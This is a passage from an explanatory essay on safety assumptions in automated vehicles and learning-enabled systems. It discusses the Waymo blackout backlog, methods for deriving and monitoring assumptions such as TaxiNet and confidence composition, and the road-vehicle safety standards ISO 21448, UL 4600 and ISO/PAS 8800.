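The international rules for automated lane keeping on motorways require less of the driver. After the car asks for a takeover, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds, and if the driver doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a stop. This design is sounder because the driver's failure to respond doesn't directly cause a crash. But the car must recognise at least ten seconds ahead that it will need help, and it can't do that for obstacles its perception misses.

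### Remote help during a blackout

Robotaxi companies use people differently. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, the car slows or stops and requests advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer it. The assistant doesn't need to watch continuously or react within seconds, which avoids much of the trouble with relying on drivers. But an assistant must be available and must give the right answer. In Austin, one gave a wrong answer after failing to recognise an active school bus.

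On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. The mayor, who had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles, asked the company to get them off the road.

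Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one city in one day, about seven for each car there. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog delayed the answers.

If each of 1,000 cars needs an assistant's help on average once every 100 minutes, and each answer takes half a minute, the cars send ten requests a minute and keep an average of five assistants busy. With ten assistants and independent requests, a standard queueing formula gives a 96% chance that an assistant is free when a request arrives, and an average wait of a fraction of a second.

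Suppose a blackout affects 500 cars, and each moving car needs help every ten minutes because it keeps reaching dark signals. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, but ten assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until 300 cars are waiting and the 200 still moving send only 20 requests a minute. Each waiting car then waits 300/20 = 15 minutes for an answer that takes half a minute, and this continues as long as the power is out. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long its cars waited.

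A larger fleet makes independent requests easier to handle. If the fleet becomes four times as large, the average number of requests also quadruples, but random fluctuations around it only double, so the company needs fewer spare assistants per car. A blackout across the whole area still affects every car at once, so the peak in requests grows in proportion to the fleet.

Each stop was reasonable on its own, since a car should wait when its software is uncertain about an intersection. But together the stopped cars blocked streets that fire engines needed. A safety case that examines one car at a time would not reveal this problem.

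Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, 500 cars that each needed help only every 50 minutes would send ten requests a minute, which the ten assistants could answer. But people would then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the company has to be confident that the cars judge dark intersections correctly.

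Adding staff is the other option. In the example, an ordinary day keeps five assistants busy, but 25 could barely keep up with the blackout. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake, and both favour additional permit requirements as fleets grow.

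More assistants would not help if the cars couldn't reach them. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and experts told Axios they suspected that lost connections had contributed to the stoppage. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account. An earthquake could cut power and mobile service across a whole city, and each car would then have to find a place to stop, out of the way of fire engines, without asking anyone for help.

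## How assumptions are written down, derived and checked in operation

A fallback can respond only to detected failures, and engineers cannot build a check for an unstated assumption. The common advice is therefore to make assumptions explicit. This works only if engineers can find the assumptions and state them in terms a machine can check, and if someone or something notices a violation in time to act.

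### Calculating what a network has to get right

Engineers can calculate some assumptions. At 15 m/s, the braking car needs 7.5 + 112.5/*a* metres to stop, where *a* is its deceleration in m/s². If the detector reports 30 m and overestimates the distance by *e* metres, the car has 30 − *e* metres. It therefore stops in time exactly when

*e* < 22.5 − 112.5/*a*

This is the weakest assumption that guarantees the result, because it excludes only the situations in which the car would crash. It also accounts for weak brakes and detector error occurring together, which separate limits on each do not. At a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², the overestimate must stay below about 2.05 m, so the formula excludes the earlier case in which weak brakes and a 2.5 m overestimate together caused a collision.

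Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated this kind of calculation for systems in which a neural network interprets camera images. Their case study is TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading as it taxis. Nobody can analyse the network over all possible images, so they left it out of the model and calculated the conditions its outputs must satisfy.

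1. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a transition system, a finite set of states joined by labelled steps. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the middle or on the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right. An error state stands for being more than 8 m from the centre line or turned more than 35° away from it.
2. Check that the model never reaches the error state when every estimate is correct. If it does, the controller needs repair first.
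3. Now let the network output anything. Working backwards from the error state, mark every state from which the aircraft can get there before the network's next output.
4. Merge the states that an observer could not tell apart from the network's outputs alone. If a merged group contains an error, treat the whole group as an error.
5. Delete the error state and all transitions leading to it.

What remains describes the sequences of outputs that are certain to keep the modelled aircraft safe. For example, the aircraft starts in the middle of the taxiway, pointing straight ahead. If an output makes the controller turn right, the aircraft ends up on the right side, pointing right. The next output must produce a left turn, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle.

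That output need not be correct. Three of the nine possible outputs produce a left turn, including the false one that the aircraft is in the middle and pointing right. Păsăreanu and colleagues keep the aircraft's true position in the analysis, so they can list which wrong outputs are harmless in each position. This gives a learned component a written specification derived from what the whole system needs, which such components normally lack. Their industry partner uses these lists to work out requirements for the network.

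The coarsest model has 99 states and yields an assumption with seven states. Dividing the position into 101 intervals and the heading into three gives the network 303 possible outputs and the model 92,709 states. The resulting assumption has 301 states and took 81.5 seconds to calculate on a laptop.

The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor that halts the aircraft at the first forbidden output. In the model, the aircraft then never leaves the taxiway, but it may halt often, and halting is a much better option on a taxiway than on a motorway. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and found that the probability of a forbidden output approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The error rates in their model help to explain this. When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, the network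 causes a needless right turn about 29% of the time, and the next output is then forbidden about 26% of the time. These rates do not apply to a real aircraft, because the coarse model exaggerates how quickly a small error becomes dangerous.

The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position. It works because each command moves the modelled aircraft in exactly one way, but a crosswind may put a real aircraft somewhere else. The method therefore replaces an unverifiable assumption about a network with assumptions about aircraft motion that engineers can measure. This is an improvement, but the result still holds only if the assumptions about motion are true.

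### Mining simulations and questioning experts

Many industrial models are too large or irregular for such an analysis, but engineers can still run them. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) describes how to learn assumptions from the runs. The engineers supply the range of each input signal. The algorithm proposes a formula about the inputs, searches for runs that contradict it, and uses a decision tree to separate the inputs that led to good behaviour from those that led to bad. It repeats this until it finds no more contradictions or reaches a limit. If it fails, it can fit a formula to the good runs alone, but that formula may be too narrow to apply beyond them.

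Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, generated candidate formulas by repeated variation and selection, and used a model checker to test whether they were sufficient. For part of a satellite's control system, the results were close enough to the engineers' handwritten assumptions to be useful in practice. This is encouraging evidence that the method finds assumptions experts already know, though weaker evidence that it finds ones they have overlooked.

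Derivation covers everything the model can do, unlike mining, which covers only the runs it tested. Neither can produce an assumption about a quantity that the model leaves out, so a model of the braking car with no variable for water depth cannot yield a condition about floods.

People who operate a machine may know about such quantities, but they can be wrong. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) studies a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. A guide on the vehicle pushes the cable down, and sudden peaks in the load on the guide can force it to retract. Four experts named seven likely causes of these peaks. The researchers turned each testable cause into a measurement, such as the average change in speed between 60 and 36 seconds earlier, and checked whether its effect was consistent across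 cables.

On the first site, with 42 cables, they confirmed two of the seven beliefs: that pushing the cable deeper raises the risk of a peak, and, less firmly, that an unsteady load does. Soil type had inconsistent effects. They could not test three beliefs because the uniform sand contained no boulders and gave the operators no reason to make the manoeuvres in question. The two confirmed effects appeared again on a second site with harder soil. Boulders had no consistent effect by themselves, but peaks were more likely where a high boulder risk coincided with denser soil.

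The data did not support the remaining belief, that speeding up causes peaks. Scaramuzza and Tamburri warn against reading too much into this, because operators may speed up only when conditions are easy. If so, the records would not show the danger because the operators avoid it. A company that dropped the assumption on this evidence and let software choose the speed could bring the danger back. Records from a closed loop show how the machine behaves under its current operators, and for the same reason they are poor independent samples.

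*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using large language models to read requirements and manuals and suggest missing assumptions. Engineers would need to check every suggestion for consistency and against the system's observed behaviour. An engineer who starts from a long generated list may also look less carefully for assumptions it leaves out.

### Cataloguing assumptions that have failed

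Engineers can also learn from assumptions that have proved false. Di Placido and colleagues, who described the drone that kept hitting a wall, use the term "design illusion" for continued reliance on an assumption that no longer holds. They propose a four-step process for collecting such cases.

Engineers first identify candidate assumptions by searching models and code and comparing what they find with repeated deviations in operation. They then classify each assumption as explicit or implicit, and by whether it concerns perception, computation or actuation. Next they record where it came from, the conditions under which it holds, how much confidence it deserves and what happens if it is false. Finally, they use this record in later designs. For the drone, the record might include the maximum error in the distance estimate, the resulting collision and the extra distance needed to prevent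 it.

The proposal is only conceptual, and nobody has tested whether such a catalogue would prevent failures, but it is plausible because accident investigators have long worked in a similar way. The catalogue's usefulness depends on how general its entries are. An entry such as "localisation drifts near reflective walls" may help the next drone team. A list of individual incidents would be too specific, and an entry such as "sensors can be wrong" would be too vague.

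A project funded by the US National Science Foundation may provide some evidence. Ivan Ruchkin, who co-wrote the survey of stated assumptions, leads it at the University of Florida from June 2025 to May 2030. He writes in *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that it will produce a catalogue of typical assumptions that should carry over between fields. The project also covers methods for validating assumptions before and during operation, and for recovering when one fails. The planned tests use small racing cars, underwater vehicles and models of street traffic.

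### Logical, temporal and probabilistic statements

The form in which engineers write an assumption determines what can count as a violation. The table lists three assumptions about the braking car on a dry road.

| Form | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The car can decelerate at 5.5 m/s² or more, and the detector overestimates the distance by at most 2 m | *a* ≥ 5.5 ∧ *e* ≤ 2 |
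| Temporal | Whenever an obstacle comes within 30 m, a report follows within 0.2 s | □(*d* ≤ 30 → ◇[0, 0.2] report) |
| Probabilistic | The detector overestimates the distance by more than 2 m in at most one approach in 1,000 | P(*e* > 2) ≤ 0.001 |

Here *d* is the true distance, □ means "at all times" and ◇[0, 0.2] means "at some point in the next 0.2 seconds".

A logical statement describes a single moment, while a temporal one can also limit how long an error lasts. This limit matters for learned perception because misses come in runs. At 30 images a second, the temporal assumption allows a gap of about six images. If the distances are accurate and the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the car covers another 3 m during that gap and still stops 0.75 m short.

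One bad approach can refute either of these statements, but no single approach can refute the probabilistic one. To support it with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3,000 independent approaches without a larger error. They must also specify which approaches count, since the stated probability may be true for all roads together but false at dusk. The advantage of the probabilistic assumption is that a real detector might satisfy it.

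When an assumption holds only with some probability, so does the conclusion. If the brakes are adequate and the error limit holds in 99.9% of approaches, the proof shows only that the car stops in at least 99.9% of them. Several such statements can be combined, without assuming independence, by multiplying conditional probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots directed by a language model. It multiplies the probability that a plan is permissible, the probability that the surroundings are within the approved domain given a permissible plan, and the probability that the robot moves safely given both. The problems it leaves open include estimating these probabilities from data that are not independent, keeping the guarantees valid as conditions drift, and extending the method to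 several cooperating agents.

Li and colleagues found that researchers rely heavily on algebra and simple logic to state their assumptions and seldom use temporal or probabilistic statements, which leaves it unclear how much randomness their guarantees allow for.

The car may be unable to check even a precise formula. It cannot measure its own range error while driving, since it would correct the error if it could. Engineers can restrict a formula to quantities that the system observes, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for their monitor, but this makes the condition stricter. In some systems, no condition on the observable quantities guarantees safety, and the engineers need another sensor or a different design.

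### Estimating whether a proof still applies

When a system cannot directly observe whether an assumption holds, it may still be able to estimate how likely it is to hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine such estimates into a single level of confidence that a safety proof currently applies.

Engineers first prove that the system is safe under a logical combination of assumptions, such as "A₁ and A₂". They then build and calibrate a separate monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' probabilities with a function that fits the logic. If one monitor of the braking car gives a 0.9 probability that grip is adequate and another gives 0.8 that the range estimate is adequate, multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.72 that the proof applies. If the proof needs only one of the two assumptions, as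 with redundant sensors, the confidence is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98.

These formulas treat the assumptions as independent. If the assumptions tend to fail together, the result is too cautious when the system needs both to hold and too optimistic when it needs only one. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together, perhaps because of glare. The probability that both hold is 0.9, but multiplying gives 0.81. The probability that at least one holds is also 0.9, but the formula for redundant sensors gives 0.99. Shared causes are therefore most dangerous in designs that rely on redundancy.

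Ruchkin and colleagues bound how far the combined confidence can differ, on average, from the true chance of safety. The bound is the sum of three numbers:

- the probability that the system stays safe when it behaves in ways that the model doesn't cover,
- the probability that it stays safe in the model when the assumptions fail,
- the average calibration error of the combined confidence.

The first two numbers matter because the monitor will raise many false alarms if the system is usually safe even when its assumptions fail. A guarantee against overconfidence needs less, because the combined confidence will not overstate the chance of safety if the proof is sound and the combined confidence does not overstate the chance that the assumptions hold. The error bounds for the combination cover only the case of two assumptions that are independent given the combined confidence.

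The team tested the method on two systems with neural-network controllers. One is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill within 110 steps. The other is a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 m and 50 m from a pipeline, in runs where one of its fins had a 33% chance of jamming. For each system, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof, and another checked whether its recent motion matched the model. The table gives the probability that the method assigned higher confidence to a moment followed by a safe outcome than to one followed by a failure, where 0.5 is chance.

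| Basis of the confidence | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor only | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Motion monitor only | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Combination learned from joint data | 0.760 | 0.917 |

Combining the monitors helped in both systems, even when engineers had developed them separately and just multiplied their results. The assumptions also mattered for safety, since runs that violated them ended safely only 18% of the time for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle.

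These scores are still too low for a monitor to decide alone when a fallback takes over. Recalibrating the monitors to be more cautious worked for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where one monitor became less cautious in the cases where it was at least 90% confident. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning.

How early a warning must come depends on the machine. The underwater vehicle's monitors predict the next 30 seconds. On the cable-burying vehicle, the front tools meet the soil 15 m ahead of the cable guide, so at 250 m an hour the operators have about 3.6 minutes before the guide reaches it. Scaramuzza and Tamburri's model predicted load peaks up to three minutes ahead, scoring 0.84 on the table's scale, and fits in 32 kilobytes of memory. The braking car's controller has about a tenth of a second between the detector's report and the last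 moment for braking. A monitor that needs several seconds of evidence is useful there only for slow changes, such as worn brakes or a wet road.

### What the standards for road vehicles require

Companies record their assumptions in the safety case, and three documents guide how they do this for automated vehicles. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from an incomplete specification or inadequate performance, while ISO 26262 covers component faults. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but it addresses the same kind of failure as when a drone hits a wall even though its parts work and its code is correct.

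Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that turn a weakness into a hazard. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and separately evaluate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Permitted remedies include restricting the function and handing control to someone else. The 2022 edition is still in force, and ISO began studying a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026.

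UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its current third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard requires a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would cast doubt on a claim in the safety case if they crossed a set threshold.

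The newest of the three is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a less formal type of document than a full standard. The August 2024 draft has one clause on the assurance argument (the reasoning in a safety case) and another on operation, which covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and renewed approval after retraining. An annex shows how to attach a separate justification to an individual assumption, so that a reviewer can ask what supports it. For the braking car, such a record might look like this.

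| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops short of stationary obstacles |
| Conditions of use | Dry roads, up to 15 m/s |
| Assumption | The detector overestimates the distance by more than 2 m in at most one approach in 1,000 |
| Support | 3,000 independent recorded approaches without a larger error |
| Indicator in operation | Share of approaches with a larger error, calculated afterwards |
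| Response if it exceeds the threshold | Lower maximum speed until engineers have found the cause |

The indicator partly solves the problem that the car cannot observe its own range error. Once the car has reached the obstacle, software can use the distance travelled to calculate what the detector should have reported. This is too late to help with that approach, but it shows whether the assumption still holds for the fleet.

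*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a network that recognises stop signs. Engineers must trace each requirement for the network to a source, which may be a higher-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. They also define the permitted inputs both as driving conditions and as properties of the images. Software can reject images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the network, which lets the network's designers assume a minimum image quality.

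Hawkins uses assumptions about the maximum speed, the worst braking performance and other factors to derive a requirement that the network correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 m. Tracing the requirement to these assumptions is useful because engineers can then find it easily if the speed limit changes. But the requirement also rests on an unstated assumption that misses are spread over many signs. A network that misses one sign in 20 completely and detects the rest perfectly would also meet it. The 95% figure is sufficient only if the architect also specifies how many detections each sign needs, which Hawkins explains is possible.

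A company can follow all three documents and still have a false assumption in its safety case. The documents are useful in practice because they give every listed assumption a place, a justification and ideally a measurement that could refute it.

### Assumptions that nobody thought to list

The main objection to this approach is that engineers handle the assumptions they list, but the one that fails is not on the list. The failures of Waymo's cars give this objection some support. Before December 2023, an engineer could have reviewed a long list of assumptions about traffic without thinking of a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

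A monitor can detect a failure without identifying its cause. The assumption "the vehicle moves as the model predicts" is false when a fin jams, when a tyre bursts and when the road is icy, so one monitor covers all three and others that nobody has considered. Ruchkin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no complete list of hazards. However, such a monitor detects a problem only after it has affected the motion. It also misses problems that don't make the motion differ from the prediction, such as a car driving between the cones into a closed freeway lane.

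Field monitoring can fill some of this gap. Companies can count outcomes that should be rare whatever their cause, such as emergency braking, disagreements between sensors or calls for remote help. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus fault after they saw such events becoming more frequent. They could do this without anyone having listed in advance the assumption that predictions of a bus's intentions would stay compatible with an older rule. But someone had to recognise that passing a stopped school bus was worth counting, and the company had already released the software.

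Incident reporting extends the same idea across companies, so that when one company discovers a false assumption, the others can add it to their lists. In the United States, robotaxi companies must report crashes, which is a good start but leaves out most violated assumptions. A car that enters a work zone is equally clear evidence of a false assumption whether it hits a barrier or hits nothing. Reports of such events would outnumber crash reports and would come before the first injury. They would be most useful if they named the assumption that failed, as Di Placido and colleagues propose for their catalogue.

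None of this protects the first vehicle that meets an unlisted condition, which has to rely on spare margin and a general fallback such as slowing down. Whether it protects later vehicles depends on how fast the information reaches them. In Phoenix, the second Waymo car hit the towed pickup a few minutes after the first. A written report or a software update would have come too late for the second car, but an automatic warning from the first car to others nearby might have been fast enough.
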